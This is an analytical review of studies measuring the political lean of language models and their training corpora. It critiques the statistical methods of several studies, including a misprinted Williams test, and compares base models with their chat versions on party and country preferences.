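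On this scale, a consistent left lean can weaken a model's correlation with the public. It can also strengthen the model's correlation with a corpus that leans the same way, which is useful for a study of shared leanings. But a weak correlation with the public could mean that the model leans to one side, ranks the issues differently, or both.

### Comparing two correlations

To test whether a model agrees more with its corpus than with the public, the researchers had to compare its correlations with each. With only 32 cases, one correlation can easily exceed the other by chance. The usual test for a difference between correlations assumes separate samples, but both of these use the same model's answers to the same questions. If the corpus and the public also resemble each other, an unusual selection of cases will tend to raise or lower both correlations together.

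The statistician E. J. Williams published a test in 1959 that allows for this overlap. Call the model 1, the corpus 2 and the people 3, so that r₁₂ is the correlation between model and corpus, r₁₃ the one between model and people, and r₂₃ the one between corpus and people. The test statistic is:

**t = (r₁₂ − r₁₃) × √{(n − 1)(1 + r₂₃) / [2K(n − 1)/(n − 3) + r̄²(1 − r₂₃)³]}**

**K = 1 − r₁₂² − r₁₃² − r₂₃² + 2r₁₂r₁₃r₂₃**

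Here n is the number of cases and r̄ is the average of r₁₂ and r₁₃. If the two true correlations were equal, then with 32 cases t would be above about 2.05 or below about −2.05 only 5% of the time.

Suppose a model correlates at 0.63 with its corpus and 0.20 with the public, and the corpus correlates at 0.10 with the public.

- K is 1 − 0.397 − 0.040 − 0.010 + 0.025 = 0.578.
- The top of the fraction is 31 × 1.10 = 34.1.
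- The bottom is 2 × 0.578 × 31/29 + 0.415² × 0.90³, or about 1.36.
- The square root of 34.1 / 1.36 is about 5.0, and t is 0.43 × 5.0 = 2.15.

This just passes the threshold, so with 32 cases even a gap of 0.43 is barely convincing. Suppose instead that the model's correlations are 0.53 with the corpus and 0.48 with a group of people, and that the corpus and the group correlate at 0.30. Then t is 0.28, far too small to show a difference. The correlation with people would have to fall to about 0.14 for the test to detect one.

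The formula in the paper by Xu and colleagues, and on their poster, mistakenly has 1 + r₁₂ where the standard version has 1 + r₂₃. Diedenhofen (2022) gives the standard version in *Comparing Correlations*, the manual for a statistics package, and notes that James Steiger's 1980 article on such tests does too. A published example in *Tests of significance for correlations*, the help page for a similar program, confirms the standard version. For correlations of 0.4 and 0.5 with r₂₃ = 0.1 and n = 103, the page gives t = −0.89, as the standard formula does, whereas the misprinted formula gives −1.01.

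Swapping the corpus and the people also exposes the error, because the swap should only reverse the sign of t. With the first set of invented correlations, the misprinted formula gives 2.62 in one order and −2.25 in the other.

The error probably comes from mixing two ways of numbering. In their explanation of the test, Xu and colleagues assign the number 3 to the entity that both correlations share, and with that numbering 1 + r₁₂ would be correct. Misprints of this formula are common. Diedenhofen found errors in three other articles, and *The Hotelling/Williams Test for the Difference Between Two Dependent Correlations* carries a notice correcting its own version.

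If the error is only in print, it does not affect the study's results. If the researchers' software also contained it, some of their t values are too large (by about 22% in the first invented case), and differences that barely passed the threshold might not be significant.

### What the comparison found

The two OLMo models give the best evidence because they were trained on Dolma itself. The correlation with Dolma was 0.63 for OLMo-Instruct and 0.57 for OLMo-SFT. Correlations this high would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 times. Both models were also significantly closer to Dolma than to any group of people in the survey.

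A correlation of 0.63 is substantial, but it means that differences between cases in Dolma predict only about 40% (0.63 squared) of the variation in OLMo-Instruct's support for the rulings. Because the number of cases is small, the correlation's 95% interval is wide, from about 0.36 to 0.80.

Llama 3 70B's correlation was 0.53 with RedPajama, the stand-in for its training data, and 0.48 with Democrats. Both correlations are significantly above zero, but the Williams test found no significant difference between them. The study therefore does not establish that this model agrees more with its training text than with Democrats.

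T0 was not a clear exception to this pattern. Its only significant correlation was with the public, but a Williams test found no significant difference between that correlation and those with Democrats or any of the corpora. T0 was significantly closer to the public only in comparison with the Court's own justices, whose votes the researchers had also included. Among the five corpora, T0 was closest to C4, which resembles its training data, though that correlation was not significant.

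BLOOMZ's answers did not correlate significantly with Dolma, RedPajama or OSCAR. OSCAR is another web collection and was one of the two stand-ins for BLOOMZ's training data. Xu and colleagues suggest that BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, had absorbed different political views from text in other languages. A simpler possibility is that it answered inconsistently. The researchers gave the options in both orders, so a model that tended to pick the first option would score near 50% on every case, leaving almost no variation to correlate with the text collections.

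Some of the study's significant results are probably due to chance. The study compares eight models with five corpora, three groups of respondents and the Court, which gives 72 correlations. If none of these relationships were real, about 3.6 would still be significant at the usual 5% level. *The Hotelling/Williams Test* warns that results from such a table are inaccurate unless they are corrected for the number of tests. A strict correction divides the 5% threshold by 72. OLMo-Instruct's correlation with Dolma would still be significant at that level, but Llama 3 70B's correlations with RedPajama and with Democrats would not. T0's match with the public could easily be due to chance.

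Xu and colleagues also looked for a match with OLMo's post-training data and found no significant correlation. This is very weak evidence that post-training has little effect, because the example dialogues contained relevant documents for only 15 of the 32 cases, and the judgments of replies for only 10. With 10 cases, a correlation has to exceed 0.63 to be significant, so even one as strong as that between OLMo-Instruct and Dolma would have narrowly missed significance.

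They also cite Feng and colleagues for the view that post-training shifts a model's politics only slightly. But Feng and colleagues produced those small shifts by further training models to predict the next word in news articles and Reddit posts, not by training them on example dialogues or judgments of replies.

### Models that match a corpus they may never have read

The results for GPT-4o and Gemma are harder to attribute to training data, because the data used to train both models is unknown. GPT-4o's answers correlated significantly with Dolma, RedPajama and OSCAR, and were significantly closer to these three corpora than to the groups of people. Gemma matched the same three corpora.

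Xu and colleagues point out that the three corpora have very similar political leanings. All three draw largely on the web, and GPT-4o's training data may well do so too. If so, we would expect GPT-4o to match Dolma, and the study has found a connection between models and web text in general.

This similarity also makes it harder to trace a lean to a particular source. If Dolma and RedPajama contain nearly the same stances, OLMo's match with Dolma is not evidence that something specific to Dolma shaped the model. The evidence would be stronger if the corpora differed in their stances and each model matched its own corpus better than the others. C4 and the Pile differ somewhat from the other three, perhaps because of how their makers selected text, but the models linked to them are T0 and BLOOMZ, whose results are too weak to test this.

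GPT-4o's match could also occur if its lean came from training after pretraining, provided the people who write example dialogues and judge replies hold views common on the web.

Xu and colleagues defend their stand-ins for the models' training data as the closest public approximations. Comparing a model with the wrong text would usually weaken a correlation rather than create one, so the inexact pairings don't explain Llama's match with RedPajama. But they make it hard to interpret the failures of T0 and BLOOMZ to match their stand-ins, because either model might match the data it actually trained on.

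### One model as judge and subject

Llama 3 70B, one of the eight models under study, rated every document, so all the figures for the corpora depend on its ratings. If its ratings of ambiguous text tend to lean toward its own opinions, the corpora will appear to agree with Llama and with any other model that has similar political opinions. That could produce matches between corpora and models that were never trained on them.

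The published example of a retrieved document, from the handgun case, is a long account of Barack Obama's record on guns. It describes his early support for a ban on handguns, the bills that failed in Congress and the surges in gun sales, without clearly arguing for either side. A judge could reasonably rate it 2 or 4, depending on which passages it gives the most weight.

Xu and colleagues checked Llama's ratings against human judgments. According to the paper's appendix, a research assistant and the first author each rated 20 documents, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.76. The research assistant's ratings had a correlation of 0.70 with Llama's, so Llama agreed with a person almost as well as the two people agreed with each other. The research assistant then rated 40 more documents, and the correlation with Llama over all 60 was 0.68. The paper's main text gives the number of documents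 as 80.

This shows that Llama could usually tell support from opposition, but the check is too small to detect the bias that matters most here, an error that varies from case to case. Llama might, for example, rate documents on abortion too high and those on guns too low. Sixty documents make about two per case, which is not enough to find such an error. The check would also miss a constant error, such as rating every document half a point too high, because the researchers used Spearman's correlation, which compares only the order in which two raters rank the documents. But a constant error would not affect the study's main results, because it doesn't change the Pearson correlation either.

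Llama's own result is some evidence that its ratings don't mostly reflect its own opinions. If they did, Llama should match the corpora better than any other model does, but its correlation with RedPajama was 0.53, lower than that of either OLMo model with Dolma. Using a second judge from another company, or collecting a few hundred more human ratings, would test this more directly.

The researchers also tested whether a few unusual documents had determined the results. For each case, they drew 80% of the ratings at random, recalculated the average, and repeated this 100 times. The averages changed little, so a handful of documents is unlikely to explain the findings. But every draw used the same search terms and the same judge, so the test cannot detect a fault in either.

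### The missing match with Democrats

Only Llama 3 70B and T0 had a significant correlation with any group of people, and only Llama's was with Democrats. This is surprising, because many other tests have found that chatbots answer more like Democrats than like Republicans. Democrats and Republicans differ sharply on the court cases, so one would expect GPT-4o to support the liberal rulings and oppose the conservative ones, which should make its answers correlate clearly with Democrats'.

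The age of the surveys may explain part of the gap. Ten of the 32 cases, including those on handguns, lethal injection and race in school admissions, come from the 2010 survey. Xu and colleagues collected GPT-4o's answers in November 2024, so on these cases they compared the model with opinions from 14 years earlier, while the corpora also contain later text. Changes in opinion since 2010 would make the models look further from people than they are.

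Another possible explanation is that some of the ratings are backwards. The paper includes the prompt Llama received for rating documents, with the handgun case as the example. The Court ruled that cities cannot ban handguns, but the prompt has Llama rate a document's support for the opposite opinion, that state and local governments should be able to ban them. A high rating would then mean opposition to the ruling. Xu and colleagues describe all the ratings as support for the ruling and do not mention reversing any of them.

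Two of the figures for Dolma look more plausible when reversed. As published, the corpus is 87% favourable to the ruling against handgun bans and only 13% favourable to the ruling on Trump's tax records. If Llama rated the opposite opinion in both cases, Dolma's real support would be 13% for the handgun ruling and 87% for the tax records ruling, and the latter is almost the same as the Democrats' 86%.

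The error may be confined to the printed example and the table of ratings, since the researchers could have corrected the figures before calculating any correlations. If they did not, the effect depends on how they scored the models. If a case was reversed only for the corpora, the corpora would correlate less with both models and people. If it was reversed for the corpora and the models but not for the survey, models would correlate more with the corpora and less with people, which is the pattern the study reports. Nothing in the paper shows that this happened. Anyone with the original ratings could check by listing which opinion Llama rated in each case.

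### Limits that the researchers acknowledge

Xu and colleagues accept that a forced choice between two options differs from ordinary conversation, and they cite Röttger and colleagues' finding that models may answer differently when they can write freely. They reply that some real applications, such as voting assistants, also require a choice from fixed options. This justifies using the questions to test such applications, but not to test the answers most users see.

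They also acknowledge that averages for Democrats and Republicans hide disagreement within each party and that American court cases are a poor basis for judging a model trained on many languages. The second limit applies most to BLOOMZ.

In the version published in August 2025 at a workshop on memorisation, Xu and colleagues say the models' leanings reflect "memorized patterns" in their corpora. Their poster more cautiously attributes political bias "at least partly" to memorised content. But the study did not test memorisation, and a model could learn that most writers on the web oppose executions without being able to repeat any of their sentences. Waight and colleagues did test memorisation, for Chinese state media, by having models complete distinctive phrases.

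A keyword search also could not find all the text that might teach a model such a view, for instance a sermon on mercy or a crime novel. The 927 documents behind Dolma's figure for lethal injection sample only writing that uses the vocabulary of the dispute. Legal commentary, campaign material and news reports probably make up a larger share of that sample than of the whole corpus.

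## How much political text do training corpora contain, and which way does it lean?

Ceron, Nikolaev, Stammbach and Nozza estimated from random samples of pretraining corpora that about one document in 20 takes a political side, and that about two thirds of those documents lean left.

The paper's first version, from September 2025, centred on OLMo 2, the Allen Institute's previous model. The 2026 revision replaces it with Olmo 3 and covers that model's main pretraining corpus, Dolma 3, a smaller collection for the last part of pretraining, Dolmino 3, and the example dialogues and judged replies used in post-training. For comparison, it also includes RefinedWeb, a web collection used to train the Falcon models, and the Pile, on which EleutherAI trained Pythia.

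For OLMo 2, the researchers sampled 299,915 documents from Dolma and classified 4.2% of them as left-leaning. With a sample this large, the sampling error is less than 0.1 percentage points in either direction, so nearly all the uncertainty in the figure comes from how the documents were labeled.

### Labelling documents as left, right or neutral

Two language models, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Google's Gemma 4, each labelled every document left, right or neutral. They were instructed to consider its wording, the positions it supported and what it emphasised or left out. If only one model labelled a document neutral, the document got the other model's label. If one labelled it left and the other right, it got Gemma's label.

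The researchers checked both models against news articles that people had already labelled. Two annotators with postgraduate degrees in subjects such as political science had placed each article on a seven-point scale, and a third person had settled disagreements. The test used 1,148 left-leaning articles, 1,148 neutral ones and 627 right-leaning ones.

Each model labelled about 70% of the articles correctly. Qwen identified 73% of the right-leaning articles but only 51% of the left-leaning ones, and Gemma identified 68% and 50%. When either model labelled an article left-leaning, it was correct about 86% of the time. The models must therefore have labelled most of the left-leaning articles they missed as neutral, perhaps because they are biased towards some of the views in those articles.

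This weakness makes left-leaning text look rarer than it is. The test set had 1.8 left-leaning articles for every right-leaning one, but Qwen's labels would have given a ratio of about 1.2. If the models make the same mistakes on web pages, the corpora lean further left than Ceron and colleagues report.

False alarms are harder to allow for. Qwen assigned a political side to about 10% of the neutral news articles. If that rate held across the corpus, false alarms alone would exceed all the political text the study found, so the models must make this mistake less often on text such as recipes and computer code than on news. But even a 1% rate would account for nearly a fifth of the documents labelled as political. If those errors favoured one side, they would distort the ratio between the two sides.

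The instructions could cause neutral text to be labeled as left-leaning. They define "left" as a clear bias toward "Democratic/progressive viewpoints" and list "estate tax" as a left-leaning term and "death tax" as a right-leaning one. But "estate tax" is the tax's legal name in the United States, so an ordinary page of tax advice would contain a term listed as left-leaning. The definition also applies American party categories to text from other countries.

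### Shares, ratios and topics

About 5.4% of the pretraining documents and about 2.5% of the post-training documents were politically engaged, meaning that the models labelled them left or right. Each document counts equally, whether it is a one-line comment or a long essay.

These shares also cover only text that takes a side, not all text about politics. When the researchers grouped 30,000 neutral documents by subject, the largest groups were casual conversation, Python programming and arithmetic, but one group of 658 documents was about government and elections.

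| | Politically engaged documents | Left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | about 5.4% | 1.66 to 2.55 |
| Post-training data | about 2.5% | 4.5 to 6.3 |

The post-training data contain less political text, but that text leans further left. The imbalance was even larger in OLMo 2's example dialogues, where the researchers found 2,863 left-leaning documents and 242 right-leaning ones, or almost 12 to 1. Olmo 3's data did not show such an extreme ratio.

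Left-leaning and right-leaning documents mostly cover the same topics. Ceron and colleagues listed the 20 most common topics on each side of Dolma 3, and 16 were on both lists, including elections and Donald Trump, Israel, climate change, schools and guns. The topics only on the left-wing list concerned LGBTQ and Black communities, women's equality, racism and affordable housing, while those only on the right-wing list concerned Christianity, markets and prices, tax bills in Congress and the regulation of internet providers. A model could therefore learn a political lean from the balance of opinion on a shared topic, or from training on text in which some subjects are discussed mostly by one side.

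### Counting news outlets

Ceron and colleagues also estimated the left-right balance from the documents' web addresses. They used 94 news outlets and called an outlet left-leaning if human annotators had labelled more of its articles left than right. They counted how many documents came from each kind of outlet. This method could not cover the Pile or the post-training data, which include no addresses.

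Left-leaning outlets supplied 1.34% of the documents in RefinedWeb and right-leaning outlets 0.22%. In Dolma 3 the figures were 1.09% and 0.20%, and in Dolmino 3 they were 0.10% and 0.02%. In each corpus, left-leaning outlets supplied between 80% and 86% of the documents that came from either kind of outlet.

Most of that imbalance comes from the list of outlets, of which 74 lean left and 20 lean right. If every outlet had supplied the same number of documents, the left-leaning share would have been 79%. The average left-leaning outlet supplied about 1.6 times as many documents as the average right-leaning one in RefinedWeb, 1.5 times as many in Dolma 3, and 1.1 times as many in Dolmino 3. An earlier version of the study corrected for the makeup of the list and estimated the left-leaning share at 59% to 65%.

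The correction is appropriate if the list merely reflects which articles the annotators received, because the uncorrected figures are then too high. But if most widely read American news sites lean left, their number helps explain why web text does too, and correcting for it hides a real cause.

The researchers call this estimate "classifier-free", and people did label the outlets. But the researchers also write that they counted only documents that the two models had labelled left or right. If so, the check still depends on the models' choice of which documents are political, though not on their choice between left and right.

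### Stances on eight policy issues

A single left-right label can't be compared with a model's answers on welfare or migration, so Ceron and colleagues also measured the stance of documents on eight broad policies. A language model marked each document as supporting a policy, opposing it or doing neither. The score for a corpus is:

**corpus stance = (S − O) / (S + O)**

S is the number of documents that support the policy, and O is the number that oppose it. The score excludes neutral documents. It ranges from −1, if every document with a stance opposes the policy, to 1, if every one supports it.

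To test this labelling, two people annotated 200 documents. In the current version, Qwen3.6 found an average of 88% of the stances that the annotators had found, and GPT-5.4-mini found 84%. About 78% of the models' labels were correct. They were most reliable on migration and least reliable on law and order. The test was small, since only 26 to 68 of the 200 documents took a side on any one policy.

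The next table applies the formula to the counts that the researchers published, which for Dolma come from the OLMo 2 version.

| Policy | Supporters count as | Dolma | RefinedWeb | The Pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More environmental protection | left | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Liberal society (such as minority rights) | left | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Larger welfare state | left | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
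| Open foreign policy | left | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Law and order | right | −0.15 | −0.13 | −0.16 |
| Restrictive migration policy | right | −0.17 | −0.09 | −0.07 |
| Free-market economic policy | right | −0.52 | −0.49 | −0.47 |
| Restrictive financial policy | right | −0.56 | −0.41 | −0.47 |

All 24 scores fall on the left-wing side, though some only slightly. On migration, the Pile had 459 documents in favour of restrictions and 533 against. On free-market policy, opposing documents outnumbered supporting ones by about three to one in each corpus.

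A score of zero on this scale means an even split between supporting and opposing documents, but public opinion need not be evenly split. Dolma's score of 0.60 on environmental protection means that 80% of the documents with a stance were in favour. In a country where 80% of people also wanted more protection, that text would match public opinion exactly and still count as left-leaning. The left and right labels are based on party positions in the United States and Europe, and they don't always fit. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that a restrictive financial policy can belong to either side, since left-wing parties may raise taxes to reduce a deficit.

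### Comparing the text with the models

The researchers put the 239 European statements to the models in six wordings, each with 12 different instructions and 30 replies, which makes 2,160 answers per statement. A model's response to a statement, r, is the number of times it agreed minus the number of times it disagreed, divided by the total of the two. The score for a policy then combines all the statements that bear on it:

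**model stance = Σ |r| × a × r / Σ |r|**

Here a is 1 if agreeing with the statement means supporting the policy and −1 if it means opposing it. Multiplying by |r| gives more weight to statements that the model answers consistently. Suppose three statements concern welfare, and the model's responses favor a larger welfare state with strengths of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. The plain average is 0.53, but the weighted score is (0.81 + 0.25 + 0.04) / 1.6, or 0.69. The weighting keeps inconsistent answers from diluting the score, but it also makes a model's position look stronger than its average answer.

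The Pearson correlation between model and corpus scores on the eight issues averaged 0.88 across the pairs of models and datasets. The lowest correlation, 0.66 for Pythia and the Pile, was not statistically significant. The average is much higher than the 0.63 that Xu and colleagues found for the best match between an OLMo model and Dolma, but each correlation here uses only eight issues, compared with their 32 cases. With eight points, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.88 runs from about 0.46 to 0.98. The interval around 0.66 runs from just below zero to 0.93, so Pythia could match its corpus as well as the other models do, or not at all.

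As in the Supreme Court study, the corpora are also too similar to show which of them influenced a model, because almost any of them would appear to predict almost any of the models. Their stances correlate at 0.96 on average, and those of RefinedWeb and the Pile correlate at 0.997. Dolma 3 and the Pile correlate at 0.95, so any model that correlates at 0.88 with Dolma 3 must mathematically correlate at 0.69 or more with the Pile, even if it was never trained on the Pile.

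The way the issues are scored is a further problem, because supporting the policy is the left-wing position on four of the eight issues and the right-wing position on the other four. Left-leaning models and left-leaning corpora will therefore both tend to have four positive scores and four negative ones. A model that took the left-wing side of every issue with equal strength would have learned nothing about the issues on which its corpus leans most strongly. Its scores would still correlate at 0.93 with the Dolma scores in the table, 0.91 with RefinedWeb and 0.90 with the Pile, all above the study's average.

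The correlations confirm that the models and the text lean the same way, but they are poor evidence that the two match more closely than that. A more demanding test would score every issue so that positive always means left, then check whether the models lean most where the text does. An informal check on law and order is consistent with this pattern, since the text is close to balanced on that issue and the models had no clear position on it in the OLMo 2 analysis. Foreign policy is poorly suited to any such comparison because the European statements are mostly about the European Union, while the documents cover topics such as Ukraine, the Middle East and Guantánamo.

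In the earlier study of reworded statements, the answers of two commercial models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B, moderately favoured free-market policies and supported law and order, whereas documents in the open corpora mostly opposed both. If those two models learned from similar web text, something other than the balance of stances in that text must have produced their answers.

In an earlier version of their paper, Ceron and colleagues called the makeup of the training data "a key factor shaping model outputs", but in the current version they more cautiously describe the link as associative. They also suggested in the earlier version that heavily politicised documents be removed before pretraining. These are only about a twentieth of the total, so a developer could probably do without them, but the study did not test whether a model trained without them would lean less.

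### Other audits of web text

A separate analysis of C4, Google's cleaned collection of web pages, gave similar results on social issues but different results on economic ones. *From Data to Model in Bias* (2026) had a language model judge text on 15 sensitive topics from the viewpoints of several invented people. It found strong progressive leanings on gender equality, LGBTQ rights and abortion rights, and a fairly even balance on economic topics. The researchers used equivalence tests, which check whether a difference is small enough to ignore, so the economic result is evidence that any lean is small, not just a failure to detect one.

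The two studies' results on economics may differ because of the choice of topics, the corpus or the labelling method. Ceron and colleagues asked about broad policies such as deregulation and welfare, and a narrower economic question could divide writers more evenly. Invented viewpoints are also a questionable measure, given how much models exaggerate the views of the people they imitate. Both studies found that C4 and similar corpora lean left on social and cultural questions.

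*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) summarises audits that found C4's English text heavily skewed toward Wikipedia, patents and American news sites such as the *New York Times*. An older audit, *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), shows how the mix of outlets affects the associations a corpus contains. It found that a question-answering model favoured some ethnic groups over others, and that this bias correlated with the sentiment of the words around each group's name in C4. The gap in sentiment between "Jewish" and "Arab" was 7.5% in C4 as a whole and 4.5% in its *New York Times* articles, but there was no gap in articles from the Qatari broadcaster Al Jazeera.

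### Why web text leans left

A corpus's political lean depends partly on who writes and recommends the pages that developers collect. OpenAI built GPT-2's corpus from pages linked on Reddit that had received at least three upvotes. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, examined an open copy of that corpus and found that 1% of its web domains supplied 75% of the documents. The largest were the BBC and the *Guardian*, with 1.5% each, followed by the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times*. In 2016, most Reddit users were young and male, and 43% called themselves liberal, compared with 19% who called themselves conservative.

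Reddit's influence extended beyond the pages its users had linked to. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a quality filter to distinguish Wikipedia, books and Reddit-linked pages from random web pages, then used it to select other web pages for the training data. Pages that resembled those Reddit users liked were more likely to be included.

Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this filter and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. It gave higher scores to articles from larger schools and from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. Political writing also scored higher. Among opinion pieces, those about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food, and each doubling in length added 9 points. The filter's scores were not related to how factual a news source was.

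Educated urban areas of the United States vote more Democratic than rural ones, so such a filter could plausibly move a corpus to the left. But it can't be the whole cause, because RefinedWeb also leans left, and *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) lists it among the corpora built without a quality filter. Filters may still add to the lean. Dolma's web pages passed through one, and Dolma scores further left than RefinedWeb on all eight issues in the table, although the two corpora also differ in other ways.

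Publishers' decisions to block AI companies have probably had the opposite effect. A website can use a file called robots.txt to list the crawlers (programs that collect web pages) it wants to keep out. In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) read these files for 3,668 news outlets and found that 58.0% of politically neutral outlets blocked OpenAI's crawler, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning and 4.1% of right-leaning outlets.

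Blocking AI crawlers therefore removes neutral news most, followed by left-leaning and then right-leaning news. It also came too late to explain the lean of older corpora such as the Pile, which EleutherAI finished in 2020, because OpenAI didn't announce its crawler until August 2023.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared the parts of FineWeb, an open web corpus, that date from 2020 and 2025. The share of strongly partisan right-wing content rose from 19.3% to 24.8%, and that of strongly partisan left-wing content from 18.9% to 22.4%. It is unclear what these are percentages of, since strongly partisan outlets can't make up two fifths of a general web corpus. The two sides were about equal in both years, with the right slightly ahead, whereas Ceron and colleagues found a large left-wing majority among news outlets. The results may differ because the studies used different lists of outlets. Bouchaud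 and Ramaciotti used ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check and counted only strongly partisan sources, which leaves out moderately left-leaning newspapers.

Blocking also changes the quality of the news that AI crawlers can collect. *Selective Participation in the AI Data Commons* (Zhu, 2026) studied 9,611 publishers and found that 47% of the most factual outlets restricted at least one AI crawler, compared with 8% of the least factual. Outlets at the ideological extremes were more accessible than others. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) also found that 60.0% of reputable news sites completely blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites.

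Robots.txt files affect only new collection, so old copies remain in circulation. Of the text in FineWeb's educational subset that was collected before 2024, more than 20% comes from sites that now refuse the crawler that collected it. Licensing deals may also lead companies that once drew on much the same web to train on different selections of news. The *Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Post*, the *Washington Post* and *Le Monde* admit OpenAI's crawlers but refuse others by name.

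## Does the lean come from pretraining or from later training?

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones by roughly two to one in open pretraining corpora and roughly five to one in Olmo 3's post-training data, so either kind of data could account for a chatbot's lean.

If the lean comes from pretraining, a base model should already have it, on much the same issues as the chat model made from it. Two chat models built on the same base should also lean similarly, even if their developers used different post-training data. If the lean comes from post-training, the base model should be close to neutral, and chat models with the same post-training data should lean similarly, whichever base they started from. Post-training might also strengthen a lean that was already there, in which case the base model would lean weakly and the chat model strongly in the same direction.

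### Base models compared with their chat versions

Rozado and Santurkar's team both found that base models were nearer the political centre than chat models, but neither could explain why. Later researchers compared the base and chat versions of the same models. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* put policy questions from the 2022 and 2024 Cooperative Election Study to three such pairs and placed their answers on a scale built from voters' answers. In 2022, self-described strong Democrats averaged about −3 on this scale, and self-described strong Republicans about 4.2.

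| Model | Shift to the left, 2022 questions | Shift to the left, 2024 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Falcon 3 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.0 | 1.6 |

All three chat versions ended up close to the strong Democrats. Qwen's shift on the 2022 questions was nearly half the distance between strong Democrats and strong Republicans. Llama's base version, however, already scored −1.73 on those questions, so more than half of its final lean was there before post-training. The researchers conclude that post-training introduces the lean or substantially amplifies it, but Llama's 2022 result fits only amplification.

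The base models' central scores may also be misleading. The researchers dropped a fourth model, Mistral Nemo, because its base version always chose the first option. The other three usually gave the same answer in either order, which rules out a preference for the first option but not for a particular word. A base model that answered "support" to almost everything would pass this check, and would score near the centre if the survey mixed left-wing and right-wing proposals. The three base models did give a near-even mix of liberal and conservative answers, but this could reflect either moderate views or little response to the questions' content.

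In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) had 11 models respond in their own words to 89 statements from the Political Compass and the World Values Survey. They presented each statement in three versions, one reversed, and with ten different introductions. In all three families with public weights, the chat models scored to the left of the base models, which scored around zero. But those scores are poor evidence that the base models are neutral, because a model that agrees with every statement and also with its opposite scores exactly zero by their formula. Left-wing and right-wing answers to different wordings can also average to zero. The base version of Llama 2 7B looked moderately left-wing when they asked for its "opinion" on a statement and strongly right-wing when they asked it to "please respond".

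Base models should be better suited to writing news articles than to answering surveys, because an article only requires them to continue a text. *Quantifying Generative Media Bias with a Corpus of Real-world and Generated News* (2024) compared articles by base and chat models and found a significant political shift only in those by chat models. This is better evidence than the surveys that the lean comes from post-training, although the researchers suggest that the chat models may have picked up the writing style of their post-training examples.

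*Hidden Persuaders* (2024), another test of free writing, found a lean in base models too. It measured how much more positive models' replies were about Joe Biden than about Donald Trump. On neutral questions, the gap in Biden's favour was 0.127 for three base models and 0.184 for their chat versions, so about 70% of the final gap was present before post-training. On questions about the drawbacks of the candidates' policies, the gap was 0.012 for the base models and 0.117 for the chat versions, so about 90% of it came with post-training. How much each stage seemed to contribute therefore depended heavily on the questions. Positive wording about a politician is also an imperfect measure of political stance, because it may partly repeat how the press described the two men.

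Olmo 3's intermediate models are public, so researchers can compare its stances after each stage of training. Ceron and colleagues found that the base model leaned in the same direction as the later versions on eight policy issues, but its stances were weak, and on two issues they were not distinguishable from zero. The example dialogues contained stronger stances than the pretraining corpora on five of the eight issues, and the judged replies did on three. Later training seems to have amplified a lean that was already present after pretraining.

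Ceron and colleagues argue that the match between text and answers is already established in pretraining. The correlation was 0.91 or 0.92 for the base model and only slightly higher, 0.93 to 0.96, for the later ones. That comparison doesn't show how much each stage contributed, because a correlation doesn't measure how strong a lean is. The shared direction is better evidence, although it comes from one family of 7-billion-parameter models.

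Varying the amount of post-training avoids comparing two very different kinds of model. Perez and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, reported that more training on human feedback made models express stronger political views, for example on gun rights and immigration. The feedback could have supplied these views or made the models more likely to state views they had learned in pretraining. Durmus and colleagues, who like Perez worked at Anthropic, found that the amount of such training had little effect on which countries' opinions a model resembled.

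### Which country a model sides with

*It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) makes the strongest claim that bias comes from post-training, but it studied favour toward countries instead of parties. It compared the base and chat versions of seven models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, three from Western companies and four from Chinese ones.

The researchers wrote 79 short scenarios about conflicts between two countries. In one, a military aircraft enters another country's airspace and is shot down, and the two governments disagree about whether it strayed there by mistake. Each scenario was filled in with all 28 possible pairs of eight countries. The researchers asked the models which country had acted more justifiably, and then which had acted less justifiably. A model that really favours China should name China in reply to the first question and the other country in reply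 to the second. The main results use only the 31 scenarios in which the answers reversed in this way for at least 70% of the combinations of model and language. A looser rule that kept 75 scenarios gave results in the same direction.

Bladon and Bent report the preferences as log-odds:

**log-odds = ln P(China) − ln P(other country)**

P is the probability that the model gives to an answer, and ln is the natural logarithm. Equal probabilities give 0. If the model gives China 75% and the other country 25%, the odds are 3 to 1 and the log-odds are 1.10. A negative number means the model favours the other country, so reversing these probabilities gives −1.10.

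| Chinese model | Base version | Chat version | Shift toward China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | −0.15 | 2.91 | 3.06 |
| GLM 4 (Zhipu AI) | −1.47 | −0.10 | 1.36 |
| Baichuan 2 (Baichuan) | −0.25 | 0.17 | 0.42 |
| Yi 1.5 (01.AI) | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |

Qwen's base version leaned slightly against China, with a 46% chance of choosing it, while the chat version had about a 95% chance. The developer had pretrained the base version mainly on Chinese text, so in this case Chinese text alone did not produce a pro-China model.

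Qwen, however, is the only one of the four whose chat version clearly favoured China, and even its preference depended on how the researchers asked. An instruction to answer neutrally reduced the score on the first question from 3.09 to 1.37. When Qwen wrote a sentence or two of reasoning before choosing, the score fell to 0.84, and its final choices were almost evenly split.

The three Western models all shifted against China, by between 0.72 and 2.04. Including the first three models in the table, six of the seven families moved toward what Bladon and Bent count as the maker's side. For a Western company, that means moving away from China, not necessarily toward its own country. For example, the chat version of the French company Mistral's model disfavoured France when questioned in English.

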